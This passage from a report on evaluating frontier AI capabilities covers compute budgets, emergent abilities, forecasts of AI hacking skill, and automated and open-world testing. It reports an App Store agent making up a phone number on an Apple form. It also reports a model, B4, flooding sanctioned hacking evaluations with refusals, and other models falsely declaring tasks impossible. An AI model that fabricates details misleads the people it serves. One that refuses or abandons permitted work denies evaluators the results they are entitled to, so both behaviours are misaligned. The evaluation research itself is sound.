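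As a possible explanation, Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that early reasoning models benefited from extra tokens only up to the largest amount they had used per task in training. Some recent ones seem to keep improving well past it. If he is right, testers can't use the training limit to decide when to stop, and outsiders don't usually know it anyway.

The 14-hour estimate is shaky, though. In May 2026 the longest task in AISI's hacking suite took 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate exceeds the length of any task it tested. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and few people had been timed on them. Mythos Preview also solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of 2 hours at that budget. The 2-hour figure may come from a trend line fitted to several models, with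 Mythos Preview far above it. The newest models need very few tokens for some tasks that take an expert a full working day, so human time is an imperfect guide to the tokens a task needs.

AISI knows that its 2.5-million cap understates what models can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the cap keeps results comparable over the years, and that without it the best models succeed too often for their horizons to be calculated. A low cap therefore delays saturation, as a harder test would. That is a good reason to keep it for tracking trends, but a safety decision about a new model also needs the high-budget result.

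### Where more compute adds little

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, and a model that gives medical advice gets no such signal. McFadyen and colleagues think their scaffold or the automated grader could also be responsible.

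The scoring rule accounts for some of the gains elsewhere. The study credited a model with its best answer so far, so the curves could never fall. In runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. They dropped most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Feedback also made a large difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to submit again added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they weren't. Programmers and hackers often get that kind of feedback in real life, but someone with a difficult question about ancient history usually doesn't.

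AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Testers who replace an old model's results with a new one's could miss a task that only the old model can do.

### How to sum up a curve

Decision-makers usually want a number rather than a curve. METR's note compares the agent with a human by plotting a curve for each on the same task, with money spent on the horizontal axis.

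The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% of speed costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, or about 16 hours of work. A hypothetical agent gains 1% for $500, 1.5% for $1,500 and 1.6% for $4,000, and nothing more after that.

| Measure | Result for the invented agent | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed cost | 1% for $500 | The score is still rising at that cost |
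| Score at the plateau | 1.6% | The curve never flattens |
| Cost of a fixed score | $1,500 for 1.5%, against $3,750 for a human | The agent never reaches that score |
| Returns to spending | 0.5 points from tripling $500, then 0.1 from nearly tripling $1,500 | The gains follow no regular pattern |
| Time horizon | Passes a 16-hour task on a $500 budget | The agent's budget is unspecified; pass or fail also discards detail |
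| Expenditure horizon | $4,000, where agent and human do equally well | The agent is better at every budget |

These measures can rank two models differently. A cheap, quick model may score higher than another at $500 but lower at $4,000. The plateau is the most relevant measure for anyone worried about what a determined user could do, provided the testers have reached it.

METR tested its proposed measure, the expenditure horizon, with six long agent runs on the speedrun. It spent more than $10,000 and found horizons of between zero and $3,000. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements before human labour became better value. In this case, a larger budget would probably have revealed little. In most runs, 70–90% of the money went on the agents' experiments rather than tokens, so a test that limits only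 tokens can leave the main cost uncontrolled.

### Would a real user spend that much?

In AISI's March study, the average run with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Testers' total costs are large because they need to run many tasks several times each, but a user with one target doesn't.

Longer projects cost more but can still be cheap compared with human labour. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, models rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and passed all but one of 2,001 checks. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The model may have seen the original program in training, which would make the task easier. Many software benchmarks cap spending at $1–10 per task, so they would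 have recorded this run as a failure.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests checking whether the model's cost is rising as a share of what a human would charge. If a task is ten times as long and uses ten times the tokens, the model is doing a bigger job at the same relative cost. But if better performance on a job of the same size takes ten times the tokens, the relative cost rises, which can't go on for long before people become cheaper.

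The Last Ones passes this test comfortably. At $60 per 50 million tokens, an attempt that used all 100 million would cost $120. At 3 successes in 10 attempts, each success would cost about $400. Twenty hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for the speedrun. Even if a newer model cost five times as much per token, each success would cost about $2,000.

Cost per success can also help testers set a budget. It is very high when the cap is so low that almost every run fails. As the cap rises, it falls because more runs succeed, then eventually rises again because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the lowest point. A budget set there is sensible for estimating what an ordinary, cost-conscious user would do, but it can be too low for a safety test, because the hardest tasks may only become possible with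 a larger budget.

Some users also have reasons to pay more for a model's work than a human's would cost. A criminal may not be able to hire an expert at any price, and a government may care much more about success than about the bill. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) put typical safety evaluations at under $100 and note that a state could easily spend $10 million running a model. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the ICML conference, Brown proposes that developers' safety frameworks account for realistic high-compute use. A result at $10 million wouldn't show what a lone hacker could do with the model today, though it might show what one could do in a few years if prices fall far enough. Testers need both ends of the curve, because the low end shows what that hacker can afford now.

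No evaluator can test every model with a state's compute budget. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), some frontier evaluations already need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more compute no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. It is also working on predicting the results of high-compute runs from low-compute ones, but still lists whether this is possible as an open question.

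## Can a new ability be seen coming?

In the invented example of the laboratory robots, 60 of the 100 days of detection lag passed before the institute had a test ready. If testers could predict an ability before any model had it, they could save most of that time. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often such predictions are possible.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. On short arithmetic problems, for example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so by definition nobody could have predicted it by extending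 the smaller models' scores.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates many of these jumps. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities showed up under two scoring rules, both all or nothing. One of these rules, exact matching, gives zero to an answer with a single wrong digit, the same score it gives to random letters. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters were wrong, the sudden jump became a steady improvement.

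Suppose an answer takes 20 steps, and a model has the same independent chance p of getting each step right. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is then p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

To a tester who marks each step, the model's improvement from 16 correct steps to almost 20 looks like ordinary progress. If the tester marks only the final answer, the same improvement takes the score from near zero to a modest level, then up another 70 points as accuracy per step goes from 90% to 99%.

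Small tests make the jump look even sharper. At 70% accuracy per step, the chance of a fully correct answer is about 0.08%, so a model would nearly always score zero on a 100-question test. A much weaker model would also score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that, with enough extra questions, the smaller GPT-3 models scored above chance on arithmetic.

The reply doesn't account for every jump. Wei and colleagues had warned that exact matching could disguise gradual progress, but they also pointed to jumps on some tasks that the scoring rule didn't explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, models stayed at chance level until their loss fell below a certain value, even under smooth scoring.

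### When only full success matters

Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the practical problem of predicting jumps remains. A thief who must get through 20 locked doors gets nothing if one stays shut. Many dangerous abilities similarly require every step to succeed, so the score that matters is the one that jumps. A smooth score is useful only if it helps predict when that jump will come.

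That prediction is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose a forecaster expects next year's model to get 95% of steps right, give or take two points, which would be a very precise forecast. The model's chance of completing all 20 steps would then be anywhere from 23% to 54%. For a 100-step task, its chance would be between 0.07% and 5%. If it got 99% of steps right instead, its chance of completing the 100-step task would be 37%.

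The steps also aren't independent in practice, because an agent can notice a mistake and try again. If a scaffold lets a model with 80% accuracy retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the model gets 96% of steps right. Its chance of completing all 20 steps then rises from 1% to 44% without any new training, which would look like an emergent ability.

Finally, a tester has to know what the steps are. This is easy for long multiplication but much harder for a break-in that could take several routes.

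### Extending a trend

The simplest forecasting method is to plot past results against time and continue the line. METR's 2025 study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* did this for software tasks. It put the 50% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, at around 50 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, provides a rough check of this method. Extrapolating from 50 minutes with a seven-month doubling time gives about 85 minutes by that date. METR measured 137 minutes, which the trend would have reached about five months later. METR had noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, and a four-month doubling time would have given a little over 120 minutes, much closer to the measured value. The method worked fairly well here, but the result depended on which past period the forecaster extrapolated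 from.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, added general ability as an intermediate step. They predicted it from release dates or training compute, then used it to predict scores on agent tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would score 87% and agents with simple scaffolds 54%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the first forecast was somewhat too high. The second was much too low, since simple agents were by then scoring above 70%. The researchers had warned that their forecasts didn't account for gains from test-time compute.

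### Predicting from cheaper models and partial credit

A developer can train a series of small models and use their results to predict how a large one will perform before paying to train it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast used the logarithm of the success rate, which changes smoothly even when success is rare, and covered only problems that the small models solved at least occasionally. It was accurate for most of them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cautioned that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, earlier models had become worse at one reasoning task as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

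In 2024, Meta used two steps to forecast its large Llama 3 model's score on a school science test. It first predicted how much probability the model would give to the correct answers, a form of partial credit, and then converted that into a score. The forecast extrapolated across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute and was only slightly too low.

These are developers' own published examples, so they may be better than average. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) collected a wider set of cases in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that scores followed a simple, predictable trend on only 39% of the tasks. Small changes in the experimental setup could also alter the trend. Prediction is harder still for outsiders, because they rarely get a matched series of small models to test.

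For agents, partial credit usually means splitting a task into milestones. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024 to start a model at each milestone, measure how often it reaches the next, and multiply the results. This gives an estimate of the model's success rate even on a task it has never completed. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* and found that it underestimated the true success rate on many tasks. One reason is that a model may finish a task without passing through the milestones. In a safety test, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate because it can hide a dangerous ability.

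### Fine-tuning a model early

The third method uses fine-tuning to bring out an ability before it would otherwise appear. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, observed that fine-tuning models on examples of a task makes the jump in performance come at a smaller model size. With more examples, it comes at a still smaller size. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to how the jump moved, and extended the curve back to the case with no fine-tuning to estimate how good a model has to be before it gains the ability unaided.

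On four standard language and maths benchmarks, the method could sometimes predict the jump using only models with up to four times less compute than the first model to show it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute behind frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a fourfold gap would have given nearly a year's warning. That warning is less useful now because so much progress comes from further training and test-time compute. The benchmarks also consisted of short questions with known answers. Fine-tuning a model to attack a large network would need many examples of successful attacks, and a tester who had those examples would already have a good idea of what to look for.

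All three methods start from a task that somebody has already thought to measure. Hacking is a good test of forecasters in this favourable case, because several groups were closely measuring models' hacking ability before it rose sharply in 2026.

### How fast was hacking ability growing?

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. It called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time could well be shorter. By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model still gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result didn't depend on one unusually good release.

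AISI describes the change as an acceleration, and it probably was one, but the two estimates cover different periods and use different data. The first goes back to early 2023, while the second starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The December report relied on experts' guesses of how long each task would take a person. By May 2026, AISI had timed people on more than a third of the tasks.

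Estimates of how fast AI's offensive cyber capabilities are growing can depend heavily on the starting date. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the research firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 9.8 months when it counted from 2019 and 5.7 months when it counted from 2024.

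| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, hacking (November 2025) | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | About 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, hacking (February 2026) | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software results, as analysed by AISI | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

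The last column is what matters for planning. A team that expected tasks to become 2.8 times longer in a year would have prepared for quite different models from a team that expected 5.9 times. The recent estimates agree fairly well, considering that they come from different tasks, and anyone who relied on them in February had good grounds for choosing the faster pace. (All of them also depend on the token budget, and AISI's trend is steeper with a larger one.)

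Then, in May, AISI reported that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both of its trends. It couldn't say by how much, because the models hardly ever failed, even on the longest tasks, and it couldn't tell how long a task would have to be before they did. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time under the usual token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under that cap, and the sixth too without it.

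By a rough calculation, Mythos Preview far exceeded what earlier trends would have predicted. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. That task length would grow to about 40 minutes by April 2026 if it doubled every 4.7 months, or 28 minutes if it doubled every eight months. The tasks that Mythos Preview solved on every attempt take an expert eight hours or more. This comparison overstates the error in the prediction, because Sonnet 4.5 was not necessarily the best model at hacking at the time and six tasks are a small sample, but eight hours is still far from 40 minutes.

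### Was Claude Mythos Preview a surprise?

In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025.

The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, illustrates the dispute over emergent abilities on a small scale. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the full attack in 0 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, but the average number of steps completed rose only from 16 to 22. AISI had published its Opus 4.6 results by late March, so forecasters could have used that model's partial progress before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

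If every step were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, as in the 20-step example, an average of 16 steps would give a forecast that Opus 4.6 finishes about 22% of its attempts, and an average of 22 steps would give 46% for Mythos Preview. Both forecasts are higher than the real results. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain the difference, but a more likely reason is that some steps are much harder than others and models tend to get stuck at the same ones. AISI saw this on its other range, Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first and never reached the industrial part.

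The step counts were a reasonable warning that a model would soon finish the attack. They could not have shown whether it would take two months or eight, because the timing depended on a few hard steps.

Cooling Tower itself remained unsolved for only a few more weeks. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Forecasters who expect progress only when a company announces a new model would have missed that improvement.

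Epoch AI's June review put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. Most of that lead came from a few tests where models could still score higher, including AISI's ranges and a collection of flawed financial programs that criminals had already robbed. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview could often use a flaw to gain full control over what a program does, which earlier models rarely managed.

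The evidence on finding flaws was less clear, because spending on the search had also risen sharply. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but said the model had found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview had probably improved in other ways. The model raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could check a suspected flaw by building a working attack, and it was better at judging which flaws were serious.

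A single forecast of "hacking ability" would therefore have been confusingly wrong, because only one part of the skill had clearly jumped.

Not everyone agrees that a jump took place. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was not a break in the trend after accounting for the time that had passed and the developers' renewed ability to build larger models. He considers that renewed ability the real break. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, notes that Opus 4.6 had been a notable jump in February, which makes the April jump look less isolated.

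These views are compatible with Epoch AI's result, because a trend over time holds only if whatever drives progress keeps growing at its usual rate. If a company trains an unusually large model, the trend will fail even if the relationship between size and ability hasn't changed. A forecast based on size might have done better, but only someone inside Anthropic would have known the size in advance.

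### Zero Energy

AISI saw in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show which of the best models was stronger, so it began building harder ones.

The hardest of these, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with much stronger security. AISI built weak paths into its earlier ranges for models to discover, but it planted none in this one, so a successful model had to find a route that the designers had not intended (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, AISI, 2026). AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The work took five months.

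OpenAI's new models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary users could not expect the same results. AISI also saw behaviour that was new in its ranges. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools when the existing ones didn't work.

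Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". He gave no date, so nobody can calculate the size of the error the way Epoch AI did for Mythos Preview. If AISI had recorded beforehand its estimate of the probability of a solution by December, outsiders could now judge whether its forecasts are improving.

Tests of separate skills would not have predicted the result either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual hacking tasks. The average success rate rose from 94% to 100% in network attacks, from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 51% to 52% in evading detection. These gains look modest next to the change from never solving Zero Energy to always solving it, but small improvements in each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long attack. An attack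 that chains together ten tasks, each with an 85% chance of success, works only 20% of the time, but it always works if every task is certain to succeed. Irregular's tasks are not the steps of Zero Energy, so this calculation is only an illustration.

Partial credit, one of the better early warnings, is also harder to use on a range like this. The Last Ones has 32 known steps to count. Zero Energy has no planted route, which makes it more realistic but means there is no official list of steps.

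OpenAI noticed the change before it released GPT-6 Astra. Its framework has a "Critical" level for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level for the upcoming model because its preliminary test results were so strong. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower. This was an early measurement rather than a forecast, since the model already existed. Companies use cheaper tests during training for the same purpose.

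The evidence on the Critical level is mixed. Constantin reports that AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet that level, but Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. Irregular's targets may have been better protected than Zero Energy, or Irregular may have given the model less time. A median of more than 42 hours is long compared with most evaluations.

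### How far off were the forecasts?

Forecasters predicted the direction correctly throughout, and by early 2026 their forecasts also captured most of the acceleration. AISI presented its first estimate as cautious and shortened it within three months. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months rather than years.

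Their warnings were less informative about harm. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that software companies were fixing huge numbers of flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them. Defenders also have these models, and the companies that make them restrict who can use the strongest ones without safeguards. So a correct forecast of what a model can do is a poor guide to when damage will follow.

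Forecasters were mostly wrong about timing. In April 2026, Mythos Preview showed a level of exploitation skill that, on the trend Epoch AI used, was not expected until around November, or between July 2026 and May 2027 allowing for uncertainty. That seven-month error is longer than the five months AISI needed to build its hardest range.

Suppose an institute needs five months to build a replacement test and starts five months before the trend predicts that models will solve the current one. If a model arrives seven months ahead of the trend, it will solve the current test two months before that work begins. To have the replacement ready in time, the institute would have to start 12 months before the predicted date, or 18 months before to allow for a lead of 13 months, the top of Epoch AI's interval. The new test would also have to be hard enough for models well beyond those the trend predicts,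 and Zero Energy was not that hard.

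## How can testers find abilities that no one thought to test for?

In the invented example of the laboratory robots, 25 days passed before anyone suspected the ability existed. Forecasting can't shorten that delay. To find an ability nobody thought to test for, testers can try far more tasks than they could think of themselves, or closely watch what models do when they aren't told which steps to take.

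### Letting one model test another

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, hand the job of inventing tasks to a language model. In their system, ACD, one model (the "scientist") writes tests for another (the "subject"), which can be a copy of itself. The system repeats this loop thousands of times:

1. The scientist reads a sample of tasks from an archive, which at first contains only trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting.
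2. It proposes a new "task family", consisting of two related tasks, instructions for the subject and a scoring function, all written as a short program. The subject tries the draft, and the scientist uses the result to fix mistakes and adjust the difficulty, in up to five rounds.
3. The system finds the five most similar families in the archive and asks GPT-4o whether the new one is "interestingly new". If it isn't, the system discards it.
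4. The subject attempts the tasks five times, reasoning step by step.
5. The scoring program marks answers that are simply right or wrong, and GPT-4o judges the rest. The threshold for success is 60%.
6. The family and its result go into the archive, where they influence later proposals.

Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds for each of three pairs of models.

| Scientist | Subject | New task families | Clusters of similar tasks |
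|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

The first run cost $450, or about 34 cents for each task family it kept. About a fifth of the proposals still counted as new at the end of the run. GPT-4o surprisingly solved a 17-clue version of Einstein's riddle, a well-known logic puzzle. The researchers couldn't find that version online. In another task, the same model started with 5, added 3, multiplied by 2, subtracted 4 and got 10 instead of 12.

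To check the system's work, Lu and colleagues surveyed people online, who considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also compared the automatic scores with people's own verdicts, using a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is the share of answers the automatic scoring passed that people also passed, and recall is the share of answers people passed that the automatic scoring also passed. The overall F1, which combines the two, was fairly good at 0.86, but agreement was worse on tasks that people rated very difficult. As difficulty rose, people passed far fewer answers, while the automatic pass rate hardly changed. The scoring is therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, where a new ability would be most likely to appear.

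Even one of the successes the paper showcases is doubtful. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three flat views. The side view was a rectangle with a triangle on top, so the object should be a block with a pyramid on it. GPT-4o instead described an ordinary square pyramid and gave it two different heights, 3 and 5 units, but Lu and colleagues present the answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

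ACD automates the search, but a person still has to pick out the few results that matter from more than a thousand. The researchers first asked the survey participants, who marked about 37% of the tasks as surprising, too many to be useful. Then they asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but it flagged trivial successes and missed interesting failures, so they chose the examples by hand.

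The search is also limited by the range of tasks the scientist model can come up with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed tasks in most of the areas GPT-4o had covered and added much stranger ones, such as designing a language for an alien species that navigates by echo. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientist models. This should help, although models trained on much the same text may well miss some of the same abilities.

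ACD's most serious limitation for safety work is that its tasks are short. The subject has no tools and gives a single written answer of at most 1,000 tokens. The simulated network attack described earlier needed at least 30 million tokens, so ACD could not have revealed that ability in any number of rounds.

### Have later systems done better?

Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) made the search more systematic in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*. Their system, ACE, used OpenAI's o4-mini to divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, then write 8,529 tasks to cover them. ACE can estimate a model's score on capabilities it hasn't tested yet and use the uncertainty of those estimates to choose what to test next.

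Its answer keys seem reliable. The researchers solved 180 of the tasks themselves and found that 172 of the automatically written solutions were right. The automatic check had rejected seven of the eight wrong solutions, along with 14 of the right ones. That is a good balance for a test, because losing a sound task only wastes a little money, while a wrong answer key distorts the scores. However, mathematics is easy to check, and many of the tasks within a capability were very similar.

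ACE is also less suited than ACD to finding something unexpected. In the experiments, o4-mini listed all 78 capabilities before the testing began. ACE's estimates rely on the assumption that a model does about equally well on similar capabilities. If a model were good at one skill but mediocre at everything else in the same area, ACE would predict a mediocre score for that skill too and might never test it.

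*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to create new small models. Its system, AC/DC, merges the weights of existing models and invents tasks to decide which models to keep. The scientist has to attempt each of its own tasks, and the system runs the scoring program, which exposes many errors before the task is accepted. AC/DC can also run code that a model has written, which is better evidence than a judge's opinion of the code.

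AC/DC drops any task that none of its models can solve. That makes sense for breeding models, and many unsolved tasks are probably broken anyway. But a team scanning for new abilities should keep the unsolved tasks that are sound, so it can notice when a model first solves one.

The later systems have improved scoring, at least where a program can check the answer. ACE still relies on a single scientist model, as Afkanpour and colleagues acknowledge, and so does AC/DC. Neither tests long projects in which a model has to use tools and recover from its mistakes.

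### Giving experts a goal and a budget

Testers can use longer and messier tasks. They can give an agent one or a few large tasks, often involving real websites or customers, and study everything it does. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) calls these tests *open-world evaluations*. Testers may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues also founded CRUX, a collaboration between universities, government, non-profits and industry that regularly runs these evaluations.

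For the first one, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple breathing exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. Plenty of benchmarks test coding, but the agent also had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and deal with its review process. They report that the agent submitted the app after 45 minutes and that Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed one avoidable piece of help, when it couldn't find its login details. It also made up a phone number for one of Apple's forms, which the team discovered only later.

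The experiment cost about $1,000, but only about $25 of that went to building and submitting the app. Most of the rest went to checking every few minutes whether Apple had finished its review. The team told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because a spammer could soon use the same method to submit thousands of apps.

Experts still choose the goal in this kind of test, so their imagination limits it too. But the agent chooses how to reach that goal and may do something they didn't expect. The App Store agent, for example, found a way to use fewer tokens without being asked. The researchers had told it that it was being evaluated. This matters little for a capability test, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it believed it was being tested.

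Open-ended tests can also reveal gaps in an apparent ability. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 in API credits. The papers' original authors then graded the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. The agents completed all the engineering without help, so an engineering benchmark would have recorded only success, but the original authors gave the work overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

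The transcripts helped explain the failure. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different scaffolding, and saw nearly all the same problems. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own favourite approach to the question, which could have biased them. The sample was also tiny, at two papers, and stronger models have come out since.

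The method's general weakness is that a single success shows that something is possible but gives little indication of how often it would happen, and differences between runs can be larger than differences between models. Grading also takes a lot of experts' time. Epoch AI suggests using judging that people already do. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. Short-story contests and law reviews could allow similar tests in fields where nobody can write a scoring program.

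### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators already have a large amount of unexamined evidence, because every agent run leaves a record of what the model wrote and which tools it used. The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 of these transcripts from its hacking exercises, in which nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025 each attempted 71 tasks ten times.

Staff first read a sample of failed attempts. They then used programs to measure transcript length, count tool calls and search for phrases, and had a language model label some of the messages.

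The biggest discovery was that a model called B4 wrote almost nothing but versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" in about 30% of its transcripts, which ran to around 800 messages each. B4 usually typed this into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The ordinary score counted these runs as failures, but B4 hadn't tried the tasks, so the score didn't show whether it could have solved them.

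Some other models stopped using their tools after a while and declared the task impossible or asked the user for help. One gave up in a long letter that began "My dearest friend". Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the testers had set it to "high".

In this study, the transcripts mostly revealed reasons why a score might be too low. They can reveal new behaviour as well, as when AISI saw models build and repair their own hacking tools on the Zero Energy range. Either way, a person probably has to see the behaviour first. The labelling model chose from a fixed list of statements, which staff had based on what they had already noticed by hand, so it could count those behaviours but not discover others. (The team suggests that a better scanner might propose its own labels.)

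The team also didn't rerun the failed attempts with better prompts, so it doesn't know how many would have succeeded. Reading transcripts also gets harder as tasks get longer. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a transcript of a long project can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for anyone to read carefully. They recommend publishing transcripts so that more people can examine them.

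### Asking outsiders for tests

A testing team can also ask people in other fields to suggest tasks. An accountant or a ship's engineer knows which parts of the job are hard, and would think of tests that an AI researcher would not. The team can offer a bounty for these suggestions, or put out an open call that relies on grants, credit or goodwill.

A recent open call is *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark that the data company Snorkel AI supports. Experts can propose work from their own profession without writing code. If the organisers approve a proposal, it becomes a task that a program can grade. Reviewers check the task's quality and difficulty, and the organisers run leading agents on it before release.

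This process produces a repeatable test from the start, but requiring automatic grading may exclude work that is hard to score, such as negotiating or teaching. The contributors also propose tasks before they know what a model can do, so the call widens the range of tests without directly looking for surprises. A bounty for unexpected behaviour, with a transcript as proof, would be a better way to look for them. It would also attract many false alarms, and someone would have to pay experts to check them.

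### Evidence from use

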